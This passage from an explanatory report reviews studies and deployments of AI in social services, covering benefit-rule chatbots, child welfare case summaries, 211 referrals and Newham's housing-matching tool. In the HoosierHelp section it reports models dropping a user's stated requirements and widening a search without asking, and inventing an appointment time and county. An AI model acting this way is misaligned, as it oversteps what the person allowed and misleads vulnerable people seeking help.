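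These results may not apply to current tools, because both newer models were small and dated from 2024. The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues, study finds* (2025) reported Google's reply that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma and that the third, already available, should do better. Full case files are also much longer than 500 words. However, Rickman got similar results for both models from about 400 artificial case notes, so the contrast between them doesn't depend on one council's records.

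Llama 3's clean result doesn't show that it is free of gender bias in other tasks. Rickman cites other researchers who found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, reports that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. Those studies covered many kinds of task and included older models, and researchers may be less likely to publish a test that finds nothing. Still, a council has good reason to test the model it uses on its own kind of records.

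Rickman measured language and not care decisions, so whether the language affects those decisions is still untested. A face-to-face assessment should correct some false impressions, but he thinks expecting it to correct them all would be optimistic. An experiment could randomly give social workers either the man's or the woman's summary and ask how soon they would visit and how many hours of care they would recommend. Researchers would then need to check whether any difference remained after the visit. They would also need to know which models councils use.

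### Progress in child welfare cases

Some summaries condense a file for a particular purpose, such as checking whether a family is following its service plan. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested this with a large Canadian child welfare agency, which worried that it was staying involved with some families longer than necessary. Its records covered 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025, with 52,748 case notes. Most families also had a service plan listing activities such as learning to control anger or attending mediation.

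The researchers first used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words and meanings they share, to find the main themes in the notes and plans. Agency staff checked and corrected the themes, which included parenting, custody, health, housing and school.

They then chose 100 cases, 25 from each of four bands of case length, with 6,031 notes between them. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on local computers, so the records stayed private. The model summarised each note, then gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the summary showed the family completing or working on an activity in its plan. One researcher read and labelled every note, and asked two colleagues from the agency about unclear ones.

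Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. If p is the share of notes on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p - c) / (1 - c). In cases lasting 233 to 387 days, the model agreed with the researcher on 73 per cent of notes. The reported kappa is only about 0.4, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54 per cent.

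| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked as relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146 to 232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233 to 387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388 to 840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

The model did worse in the two longer bands, where cases more often involved courts, children living away from home and several outside services. It did slightly better in the longest band than in the one below. Its main error was to report progress where there was none. A 300-day case might have 60 notes, 36 of them relevant to the plan. At the error rates in the table, the model would mark about 42 notes as relevant, 11 of them wrongly, and miss five that were relevant. A supervisor who looked only at the total could think that a stalled case was on track.

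An agency could fix the causes of some of these errors. The researchers had removed names to protect the families, so when a plan required a particular parent to do something, the model accepted a note about anyone doing it. It also treated any mention of support as progress towards a stronger "support system", a phrase with a narrower meaning in child welfare. It missed relevant notes when it didn't recognise a hospital's acronym or the name of a form used in mental health care. A larger model with the names restored and a list of local terms might avoid many of these mistakes.

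Other errors arose because the right answer was unclear. One plan said the agency would help two separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating herself. Agency staff explained that a manager might consider this irrelevant to the plan, while frontline workers might consider it relevant. In another case, a parent kept cancelling visits with a child. The first cancellations looked harmless, but after several it was clear that the parent was failing to meet the plan. A model that judges each note separately can't detect such a pattern.

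Plans also go out of date. In the longest cases, fewer notes from the second half of the case were about the planned activities, often because a new problem had displaced them. For example, a parent under house arrest couldn't work on the relationship with a child who lived elsewhere. A model that checks progress against the old plan may do so correctly and still miss what the family needs now.

Llama 3.1 marked which themes each note mentioned, and the results showed that health, conflict and legal problems outside the plan became more prominent as the longest cases went on. This could help a supervisor see that a plan needs revising. But the evidence that models can trace themes is weaker than it first appears, because Moon and colleagues only spot-checked the theme labels and reported no accuracy figure for them. They also used the researcher's labels, not the model's, to separate notes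 inside the plan from notes outside it, and a busy agency wouldn't have 6,031 hand-labelled notes.

The kappa values also do not show how the model compares with people. The researchers reported no separate labels from a second person, so it is unclear how closely two caseworkers would have agreed.

The same weakness may affect *The Accuracy Trap*, which based families' risk scores on progress labels from a small Llama model. If those labels also overstated progress in longer cases, the risk scores would have been too low for families with more complex problems.

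### Finding the right local service

A referral has a clearer right answer than a case summary, because a food pantry is either open on Thursday evening or closed. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around 211, a free American service that refers people to local help and made 19 million referrals in 2025. The test used 3,971 entries from Indiana's 211 directory, covering 21 kinds of service. Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, each handled the same 240 conversations.

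Another language model played the person seeking help, following a hidden profile that specified their need, location, suitable times, how they could make contact, the documents they had and facts that affected eligibility. The model under test had to ask for these details, enter them in a search form and choose a service from the results. The person had two needs in half the conversations. Their first choice matched nothing in half the conversations, and the model had to ask whether the place, time or method of contact could change.

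Li and colleagues scored both the search and the final choice, counting only exact matches. The table's last two columns split the score for the final choice by whether the person's first request had a match.

| Model | Correct search | Correct service | First request had a match | First request had no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.7% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 64.2% | 72.5% | 55.8% |
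| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.8% | 61.7% | 85.0% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.0% | 57.5% | 69.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.7% | 57.1% | 78.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.0% | 57.1% | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.6% | 45.4% | 60.8% | 30.0% |

Every model chose the correct service more often than it searched correctly. A model that leaves someone's documents out of its search may still find the right food pantry if the search returns only one. In a town with three pantries, the same omission could send the person to one that turns them away for lack of identification.

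Models often made errors in times and methods of contact, and in the location or type of service. In one conversation, a cooperative user asked for help with public safety and food, and the model searched only for public safety. In another, a user needed tax help, and no service matched the requested postcode and time. The user would have accepted another town, but the model dropped the time requirement and widened the area without asking, then recommended the wrong office. A third user, looking for shelter in the town of Brazil, Indiana, told the model to hurry. The model invented an appointment time and a county and recommended the wrong organisation.

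Models did worst with users who contradicted themselves. One user said in a single sentence that Thursday morning was suitable and that it wasn't. The simulated users would clear up the contradiction if asked, but models chose the correct service in only 10 to 50 per cent of these conversations. The eight-turn limit may partly explain this, because a conversation that ended without a recommendation scored zero, and six of the seven models averaged more than seven turns with such users. The model that scored 50 per cent averaged only about four turns.

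The scores could understate how well the models would handle real referrals, because each need had exactly one correct service, whereas a real person could often use any of several. They could also overstate it, because the researchers removed about 60 per cent of the 9,987 directory entries, including many with unclear opening hours or document requirements, so the models searched a tidier directory than the real one. Li and colleagues didn't report how human 211 specialists would score on the same tasks.

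HoosierHelp also put the model in direct contact with the person seeking help. A caseworker using the same tool would probably give the facts in order and not contradict herself, so the results for clear, cooperative users may be a better guide to her experience. With those users, the models found the correct service in 56 to 85 per cent of conversations, depending on the model.

### Which errors a caseworker would notice

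No caseworker used the output to decide about a client in any of these three tests, so the error rates don't measure how many mistakes a caseworker would miss. She would probably notice a missing food referral with the client in front of her, and a local caseworker might recognise that a shelter was in the wrong county. Someone who knew a family well could see that the model had credited the mother with the father's anger management course, but a manager looking at a progress chart for 50 families couldn't. A social worker would have almost no reason to doubt Gemma's mild account of an 84-year-old woman. Comparing it with the man's version would have made the omission obvious, but that version existed only because Rickman created it.

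A more accurate model could lead to more errors that affect clients. Suppose one model makes 30 mistakes in 100 cases, but they are obvious and a caseworker catches 25, leaving five. Another makes only ten mistakes, but they are plausible and she catches two, leaving eight. She might also reject some correct answers from either model. Only tests that give the output to caseworkers can measure how often they miss mistakes or reject correct answers.

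## Experiments in which people receive advice

Most caseworkers who ask a chatbot about a rule are short of time and unsure of the answer, and the client may be waiting. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recreated part of this situation with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles-area non-profits. The questions were about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food.

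The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. They help people apply for benefits, while government staff decide the applications. Many caseworkers deal with a dozen or more programmes, so they can't know the rules of each one well.

### How the Los Angeles test worked

The researchers began with federal data on the mistakes that government staff make in SNAP cases, such as ignoring income or applying a deduction wrongly. GPT-4 drafted questions about common mistakes. Experts who had audited SNAP cases revised the drafts, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. The resulting bank had 770 multiple-choice questions, and the experiment used 89 of them. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which was allowed for an older client on disability or retirement benefits but not for a younger client without a disability.

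Each caseworker answered 45 questions, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The suggestion appeared letter by letter, as if a model were writing it.

The chatbot's suggestions were scripted. The researchers collected answers from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, then worked with the experts to pick the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where one existed, the most plausible wrong one. This let them give each caseworker a chatbot with one of ten levels of accuracy, from 53 per cent (21 wrong suggestions in 45) to 100 per cent. A test of one live chatbot would have covered only one level, and its results would have gone out of date with the next model.

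### Results with weak and strong chatbots

Without suggestions, caseworkers answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 20 to 25 per cent expected from guessing. The next table shows the results for caseworkers who received suggestions. The average chatbot accuracy in each group is calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level.

| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
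|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | n/a | 49% |
| Weak (53 to 73% accurate) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium (80 to 93%) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| Strong (96 to 100%) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Even the weak chatbots helped caseworkers. The strong ones helped only three points more than the medium ones, a difference that could be chance in groups this small. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers began to score lower than their chatbots when the chatbots were about 80 per cent accurate, and the gap was large when chatbot accuracy was above 90 per cent. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65 per cent.

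In all three groups, caseworkers would have scored higher on average by copying every suggestion. That doesn't show that a charity should let the chatbot answer clients directly, because each test question came with the relevant facts about the client. In practice, a caseworker often has to find out which facts matter and get them from someone who is tired or frightened.

Caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. At the end of the experiment, they estimated on average that 76 per cent of the suggestions had been right, but their estimates were almost uncorrelated with the true figures (a correlation of 0.04). They also accepted suggestions at much the same rate whatever the chatbot's quality. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was how often she had accepted earlier ones, so her trust seems to have been mostly a personal habit.

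In this test, caseworkers who thought more highly of their chatbot scored higher, even after the researchers allowed for its actual accuracy. Trusting the chatbot probably helped because even the worst one, which was 53 per cent accurate, was slightly better than an average caseworker working from memory. In an organisation whose staff are more accurate than the chatbot, the most trusting people would make the most mistakes.

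The suggestions saved almost no time. Caseworkers typically spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one. Reading a suggestion seems to have taken about as long as the thinking it replaced.

### The effect of a single suggestion

The researchers also compared answers to each of the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than the full set, so caseworkers scored only 38 per cent unaided. The last column of the table, explained below, is calculated from the other columns; Gosciak and colleagues did not report it.

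| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75 to 30 per cent, so more than half of the caseworkers who would have been right on their own gave a wrong answer. On hard questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy less because few caseworkers knew the answer. A correct suggestion on these questions tripled accuracy.

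The answers to four questions depended on the client's circumstances, such as age, disability or type of employment. Caseworkers answered 33 per cent of these questions correctly unaided, 68 per cent with a correct suggestion and 7 per cent with an incorrect one. Walter's hospital stay raises this kind of question, because the answer depends on how long he was there and where he slept before. Four questions are too few to prove much, but the results suggest that a chatbot's error about an exception to a rule is especially hard to spot.

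Over-reliance and under-reliance both cost points, and the balance between them depended on the chatbot. Across all 45 questions, caseworkers were right about 79 per cent of the time after a right suggestion and 18.5 per cent after a wrong one. With a chatbot that was 63 per cent accurate, a caseworker saw about 28 right suggestions and 17 wrong ones. At those rates, she would make about six mistakes after right suggestions and 14 after wrong ones. With a 98 per cent accurate chatbot, she would make about nine mistakes after right suggestions and one after a wrong one. (Some of the mistakes after wrong suggestions aren't over-reliance, since she might have been wrong anyway.)

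Gosciak and colleagues conclude that as chatbots improve, staff not using correct suggestions becomes a much larger problem than staff following wrong ones. Their figures support this in terms of the number of mistakes. This does not mean that staff should simply trust the tool more, because each remaining error would then be more likely to reach a client.

### When advice helps

The question-by-question figures make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm. Let U be the caseworkers' accuracy without advice, R their accuracy after a right suggestion and W their accuracy after a wrong one. If the chatbot is right with probability p, their expected accuracy with advice is

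p × R + (1 - p) × W

Advice helps when this is higher than U. The break-even accuracy is therefore

p = (U - W) / (R - W)

To help caseworkers with easy questions, a chatbot would have to be right more than (75.0 - 29.7) / (85.4 - 29.7), or about 81 per cent, of the time. For hard questions, the threshold is (22.4 - 13.2) / (67.7 - 13.2), or about 17 per cent. A chatbot that is right only 20 per cent of the time could therefore still help a little with hard questions, because caseworkers lose little by following it when it is wrong and gain a lot when it is right.

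A chatbot that is right 76 per cent of the time on both easy and hard questions would lower caseworkers' scores on easy questions from 75 to about 72 per cent and raise their scores on hard questions from 22 to 55 per cent. Because it would help only with unfamiliar rules, a charity would do best to offer it for the programmes its staff know least about, provided that they can recognise what they don't know.

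These thresholds are rough. The easy group contained only four questions, so one odd question could have shifted the result considerably. The sorting was also biased, because the researchers labelled most questions easy, medium or hard after the test, based on how well the unaided caseworkers had answered them. A few lucky guesses could both put a question in the easy group and raise that group's unaided score. The true threshold is probably somewhat below 81 per cent for easy questions and somewhat above 17 per cent for hard ones.

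A real chatbot's accuracy also varies with the question. In the final labelling, 31 of the 89 questions were easy and 30 were hard. The researchers had a usable wrong suggestion for only four of the easy questions but for 20 of the hard ones. They left out some wrong suggestions for other reasons, so these counts are only a guide, but the models seem to have made more errors on the questions that caseworkers also found hard. A chatbot with an overall accuracy of 76 per cent might well exceed 81 per cent on easy questions and do no harm there.

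The calculation assumes that R and W don't change with the chatbot's quality. This is reasonable here because caseworkers accepted suggestions from good and bad chatbots at similar rates. The researchers' trend line for the whole test provides a partial check. It shows caseworkers matching their unaided score when the chatbot is about 48 per cent accurate, just below the lowest accuracy tested. This is higher than the 36 per cent in the table, as expected, because the whole test has more easy questions.

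The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't. A client whose caseworker wrongly tells him that he qualifies may waste an afternoon on an application that a government worker then refuses, but if she wrongly tells him that he doesn't qualify, he may never apply, and nobody will check her answer. An organisation that cared more about the second mistake would need to know how often a chatbot wrongly rules people out, which the chatbot's overall accuracy wouldn't show.

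### How closely the test resembles casework

The ban on looking things up probably matters most, because it meant the experiment compared a chatbot with memory alone. In their normal work, 45 per cent of the caseworkers used Google more than once a day, and many also asked colleagues or consulted policy manuals. If a manual raised accuracy without the chatbot on hard questions from 22 to 50 per cent and changed nothing else, the break-even accuracy would rise from 17 to about 68 per cent. But a manual might also help caseworkers catch wrong suggestions, which would lower the break-even accuracy, so the net effect is unknown.

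Multiple choice made the task easier for the chatbot and perhaps for the caseworkers too. A tool from Nava, the company whose benefits chatbot inspired the study, answered 85 per cent of the 89 questions correctly in multiple-choice form. When the researchers removed the options, its accuracy fell to 76 per cent, often because it dwelt on minor details instead of answering the question. At work, caseworkers also have to phrase the question themselves, and they may leave out a fact that the answer depends on.

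Scripting the suggestions also had drawbacks. The experts chose the best right answers and the most convincing wrong ones, so both kinds of suggestion may have had more influence than ordinary chatbot output. The researchers also spread the wrong suggestions evenly through the test, whereas a live model's mistakes can be concentrated among one group of clients. For example, a federal law passed in 2025 ended SNAP eligibility for many immigrants, including refugees, and an out-of-date model would get their cases wrong.

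To check that participants were reading carefully, Gosciak and colleagues included a question halfway through that instructed them to choose a particular answer they would normally avoid. Of the 125 caseworkers, 37 per cent failed this check. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, arguing that divided attention is normal in this job. Excluding them changed the results little. Scores were then 50 per cent without a chatbot and 59, 76 and 77 per cent with weak, medium and strong ones. The attentive caseworkers were also misled just as often on easy questions, getting only 24 per cent right after a wrong suggestion, so carelessness can't explain most of the over-reliance.

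The volunteers may have liked chatbots more than other caseworkers do. A third had taken part in a pilot of Nava's tool, and only about one in ten had a negative view of chatbots. A more sceptical group might have followed fewer suggestions, both right and wrong.

### Risk scores and the choice between households

When a choice has no right answer, as with many decisions about who gets a scarce home, an experiment can only show whether advice changes what people choose. *Just Resource Allocation?* (Kube, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes such an experiment with 458 lay people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The advice was a predictive risk score, not LLM output. The ten pairs of household profiles that Pokharel and colleagues later used to test models came from this experiment.

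Participants gave one household in each pair transitional housing and the other emergency shelter, as in the later test of models. Some saw only the household profiles, which listed facts such as income, disability and number of children. Others also saw a forecast of each household's risk of returning to homelessness (low, medium or high) under each option. In every pair, one household was more vulnerable and the other had the better forecast.

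In a later task, participants saw only the forecasts, so their choices revealed the principle they followed. Among the 179 people who had no instructions about whom to favour, nine in ten were consistent, mostly choosing either the more vulnerable household or the one with the better expected outcome. Seeing forecasts in an earlier task made people less likely to put vulnerability first. Of the 126 consistent people who had seen them, 44 did so, compared with 23 of the 35 who had never seen a forecast before.

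People were randomly assigned to see the forecasts or not, so the forecasts themselves seem to have changed some people's priorities. Nobody had told them that good outcomes mattered more than need. Seeing a prediction of success or failure apparently led them to think about whether the home would be wasted.

Forecasts also made each person's choices more consistent, but widened the gap between people who followed different principles. People who saw only profiles chose the household with the better outlook in about four pairs out of ten, whichever principle they later followed. Among those who saw profiles and forecasts together, people who later put outcomes first chose it in about seven pairs out of ten, and those who later put vulnerability first chose it in fewer than three. Since the forecasts also affected which principle people later followed, part of that gap may come from differences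 in who ended up in each group.

The first result is more worrying for a homelessness agency, which might add a risk score to each file to help staff put the most vulnerable households first. Some staff might instead favour households that look likely to succeed, as most LLMs did with the same pairs.

The figures may not apply directly to caseworkers. The participants had no training and no clients, and were mostly white and male. The researchers had also chosen pairs on which the two principles disagreed. When they drew random pairs from the real records and divided risk into three levels, the principles disagreed in only 1.5 per cent of pairs, but this rose to 63 per cent when they drew five households at a time and used exact probabilities. A caseworker filling one vacancy from a list is closer to the second situation.

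### Copying a biased recommendation

An experiment on hiring suggests that when a tool consistently favours one group, people who review its recommendations often copy the bias they are supposed to correct. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each time, they had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates for interview. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications, so picking him showed that a participant wasn't paying attention.

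The recommendations were simulated. Some were neutral, some had a moderate bias based on tests of three real language models, and some had a severe bias that favoured one racial group completely. The researchers analysed 1,526 choices after removing those that included the unqualified candidate and others affected by an error in the recommendations.

Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices closely matched its bias. In one condition, the tool favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 74 per cent of the time, and participants preferred them 75 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without advice. When the advice was severely biased, participants preferred the favoured group in roughly 85 to 91 per cent of cases. They followed a bias against white candidates as readily as one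 in their favour.

Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still influenced by them, though less than others. Severe bias in the recommendations against white candidates for high-status jobs reduced these participants' preference for white candidates by about 45 percentage points. According to the University of Washington's summary, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of unconscious racial associations, but none of the paper's follow-up comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

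Because the four candidates were equally good, following the tool was not a mistake in any single choice, and the unfairness appeared only when the researchers added up the choices. Something similar could happen with households that have nearly the same need. If a model's advice slightly favored one group, caseworkers could defend each referral, and the bias would be visible only in the agency's totals.

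The participants weren't professional recruiters, and they knew that nobody would get or lose a job. A caseworker who has met the client has more reason to resist a recommendation, but she may have less than four minutes to decide.

### A score that improved decisions about children

The most encouraging experiment used a predictive risk score in a working public agency. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county's child protection service. When someone reports a concern about a child, a team of about five social workers has only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and can send one for only about 30 per cent of reports.

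For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the chance that the service would place the child in foster care within two years. The score was based on records that the workers could already see, and the team was free to ignore it. Teams looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

Children in families for whom the score was available went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group. Grimon and Mills also built a broader index of harm from hospital records, and it fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations. The share of families investigated didn't change, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. Hospital admissions are an indirect measure of abuse, but their advantage is that the social workers didn't record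 them.

With the score available, investigations increased for children who were actually coming to harm and decreased for children in better health. They didn't increase for children with high scores, so workers didn't achieve these gains by obeying the score. Notes from the team discussions may explain this, because teams with the score wrote more about things it didn't cover, such as who was in the family and what had changed since earlier reports. The gains were largest in complicated cases and where workers had said they were unsure.

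Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Another possibility is that workers considered which families an investigation would help, whereas the score predicted only which were at high risk. A family with a long record may already have received everything the agency can offer.

The effect on inequality is less certain. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large when teams had the score, but the estimates were not statistically significant. Black children made up only about 4 per cent of the sample. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and the researchers found no clear increase in harm as a result.

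Grimon and Mills also simulated what would have happened if decisions had been based only on the score, which was neither legal nor practical to do in reality. They concluded that workers with the score would do better than the score alone, on both harm and fairness. Because this result comes from a simulation, it deserves less confidence than the trial's main result.

### Why the results differ

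The experiments differ in too many ways to support the conclusion that risk scores help and chatbots mislead. The first difference is whether participants faced questions of fact or of value. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered questions that had correct answers, so advice could make them measurably better or worse. Kube and colleagues' participants were choosing between defensible principles, and advice could only move them from one to another. The break-even formula can't be used for such choices, because calculating R requires a right suggestion and there isn't one. An agency has to decide first whom it wants to favour, and then check whether the advice moves staff towards or away from that aim.

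The child protection trial is partly an exception. Which family most needs a visit is a matter of judgement, but the researchers could check those judgements against later injuries. Homelessness agencies could similarly track what happens to clients after a decision, although they would still have to choose which outcomes count.

The second difference is how the advice affected people's attention. The chatbot in Los Angeles supplied the answer that the caseworker had to give, so she could only accept or reject it, with nothing to add except her memory of the rule. The hiring recommendations likewise named the people to choose. Advice of this kind can replace thinking about the case. The child protection score covered only part of what the team had to consider. They still had to decide whether to investigate, and they knew things that the score left out, above all what the caller had just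 reported. Because the score did part of the work, they had more time for the rest.

This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. The social workers also decided in teams, while the other participants worked alone, and a colleague may question a number that one person would accept. Grimon and Mills suggest that group discussion contributed to the benefit. The social workers were also dealing with real children, and the score used information that they understood. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving caseworkers the same files with either a recommended decision or a short list of facts to check, and having some decide alone and others in teams.

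LLM advice can take either form. Asked whether Walter is chronically homeless, a model can answer yes or no, or it can list the dates his caseworker needs to confirm. A summary of his file might save her from searching through old notes, as the score did for the social workers, and let her ask him about last night instead. But she might not ask if she assumes the summary is complete.

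## Tools in use: pilots, evaluations and investigations

The experiments measured whether advice made people's decisions better or worse. Organisations that put a tool into daily use usually measure how much time it saves, which is easier. Saved time matters in a service with too few staff, but a caseworker can finish a file sooner without the client getting a better decision.

### The case from paperwork

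People who introduce these tools mainly cite workload as the reason. MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), a blog post from the UK housing ministry, reports that in March 2025 more than 131,000 households in England were in temporary accommodation, which councils arrange for homeless households waiting for a settled home. According to Shelter's *Round up of housing law and news August 2026* (2026), the number reached a new record in the first three months of 2026. Council officers have to gather evidence on each household, decide what the council owes it and write a plan, often using several computer systems.

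Charities also complain about the burden of administration. Frontline homelessness staff typically spend 30 to 50 per cent of the working day on it, according to a Homeless Link estimate in Housing Digital's *Homeless Link tests AI to ease admin burden* (2026). Seb Barker, chief operating officer of Beam, which sells an AI note-taking tool, says support workers can spend around 70 per cent of their time on notes alone. The two estimates differ widely and both come from organisations promoting a tool, but even 30 per cent is a day and a half of a five-day week.

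Barker gives the example of a former colleague, Graham, who assessed people in homeless hostels for detox and rehab. Graham had been through the system himself and loved the work. Then the charity replaced handwritten notes with a database, and typing up assessments added at least an hour to his day. Within months he had left for another sector. The adopters' case is strongest here, because clients lose out when a worker like Graham leaves, and accuracy tests would not measure that loss. But new software had created Graham's extra work. A charity that buys an AI tool to reduce such work should count all the time the tool takes, including the time staff spend correcting its drafts.

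Beam's tool, Magic Notes, transcribes a meeting between a worker and a client and drafts a case note, assessment, letter or report, which the worker then finalises. Barker says that independent research, including evaluations led by Rob Procter at the University of Warwick, has shown that the tool can save each professional eight hours a week. He also argues that workers listen better when they aren't taking notes, which is plausible. He gives no figures for mistakes in the drafts or for client outcomes. The eight-hour figure also doesn't show how the saved time is used. A worker might spend it with her existing clients, or her manager might give her a fifth more cases.

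Homeless Link is using a grant from the software company Salesforce to add AI functions to In-Form, its case management system, and three organisations had begun trials by September 2026. It hopes to cut routine documentation, make records more consistent and reduce burnout, and says it doesn't want to replace the relationships and judgement behind good casework. It has announced no results, and Housing Digital's account doesn't specify which documents the software drafts or how staff check them.

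The pilot will matter beyond those three organisations because hundreds of homelessness organisations use In-Form, and Homeless Link expects that the tools could eventually reach tens of thousands of frontline workers. Burnout is part of the argument for the tools, so the pilot could usefully record how many staff leave. It could also ask clients to read the notes about them, because they would notice errors that a tired worker had approved.

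### Draft housing plans

The housing ministry's project went further into casework. In England, a personalised housing plan sets out the steps that a council and a household will take to prevent or end the household's homelessness. The ministry's Local AI team found that officers short of time rely heavily on templates, which makes the plans generic, and that nobody has time to revisit them. A fair test would therefore compare an AI draft with a plan written hurriedly from a template, not with one an officer would write with ample time.

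For three months, the team worked with nine councils on a prototype, the AI Case Workspace. It drafted a plan from the assessment conversation, answered questions about a case from existing transcripts and notes, and helped officers find similar cases. Officers had to review, edit and approve everything it produced before anyone used it.

MHCLG Digital says the team evaluated whether the output was grounded in the source material, fair to different groups and clear. The post gives no scores for these criteria and no figure for time saved. It concludes only that AI could reduce administration in parts of the process, particularly transcribing conversations and drafting plans.

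Checking a draft against its source would catch an invented debt or a wrong date, but it wouldn't show whether the plan was any good. If Walter tells an officer that he gets on well with his daughter, a draft could suggest that he ask to stay with her. Every fact in it would be correct, but the officer would still have to ask whether he could live there for more than a week. To find out whether AI drafts improve plans, the ministry would need to compare outcomes for households with and without AI-drafted plans, such as how many are still housed after six months.

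The ministry has decided to continue without publishing such a comparison. It intends to add plan drafting to Local AI Transcribe, a transcription and summary service for councils, and to include homelessness teams among the first housing services to try it. It hopes to make the service widely available to them in 2027. Early versions will probably produce one-off summaries, although the ministry's own research found that plans work best when staff keep updating them.

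### Twenty names for each property

Newham, in east London, has built a tool that both describes households and selects them. The borough has about 7,000 residents in temporary accommodation, the highest number in England, and expects the cost to reach £140 million by 2028-29. *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations* (Jessel) describes how staff search spreadsheets for the 20 households that best match each available property. They consider how many bedrooms a household needs, whether it must be near medical care, whether the children have special educational needs and how much the household could pay towards the rent. The search takes a caseworker about three hours per property.

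The tool, called Domus, produces the list in under three seconds, with a percentage match for each household. Officers review the suggestions and decide. According to a council document quoted by Jessel, Domus automates search and recommendation through "a local large language model", alongside other machine learning. It therefore appears to use an LLM, but the document doesn't specify whether the LLM calculates the percentages or only handles text. This matters because the small models' rankings in St. Louis changed considerably between runs, whereas ordinary code comparing bedroom counts should give the same list from the same records.

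Nathan Nagaiah, Newham's head of AI, told Jessel that the prototype was 89.2 per cent accurate in trials, compared with less than 60 per cent for the current method. Both figures come from the council, and he did not define accuracy. The comparison makes sense if the trials checked whether each listed household met the recorded criteria, because people make mistakes when working through spreadsheets. But if the trials measured agreement with the officers' earlier choices, it is hard to see how officers could have scored below 60 per cent.

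If 89.2 per cent is the share of listed households that belong on the list, about two names in every 20 would be wrong, and an officer who knew the property might well remove them. She would be much less likely to notice a suitable household that Domus had ranked twenty-fifth, because she would have to search the rest of the waiting list to find it. Officers' review is therefore better at catching bad matches than at finding suitable households the tool has left out.

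To guard against bias, the council removes names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation before the matching begins. This should prevent the direct effect of gender that Rickman found in Gemma's summaries. It won't remove differences that arise through the criteria, as they did with the VI-SPDAT. In Newham, the criterion of being able to top up the rent could create such differences, because it favours households with more money and some groups have less. That criterion predates Domus, but a tool that applies it to every property will apply it more strictly than staff who sometimes made exceptions.

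Nagaiah says the property is often gone by the time staff have contacted all 20 households, so a faster list, besides saving work, could get a family into a flat that the council would otherwise have lost. Comparing three hours with three seconds exaggerates the gain, though, because it leaves out the officer's review and the 20 phone calls. And if Newham secures a flat that another borough would have taken, the number of homeless households in London stays the same.

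Nagaiah names data quality as one of the main obstacles. In 2024, the housing regulator gave Newham its lowest grade, C4, and a council-commissioned report later identified poor data handling as arguably the biggest cause. If a family's record lists two children when there are now three, Domus will match the family to a flat that is too small. The team wanted to reach 95 per cent accuracy before live testing, which it hoped to begin in July 2026. Newham doesn't appear to have announced whether testing began, and a wider rollout would need the full council's approval.

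### Trials that count who becomes homeless

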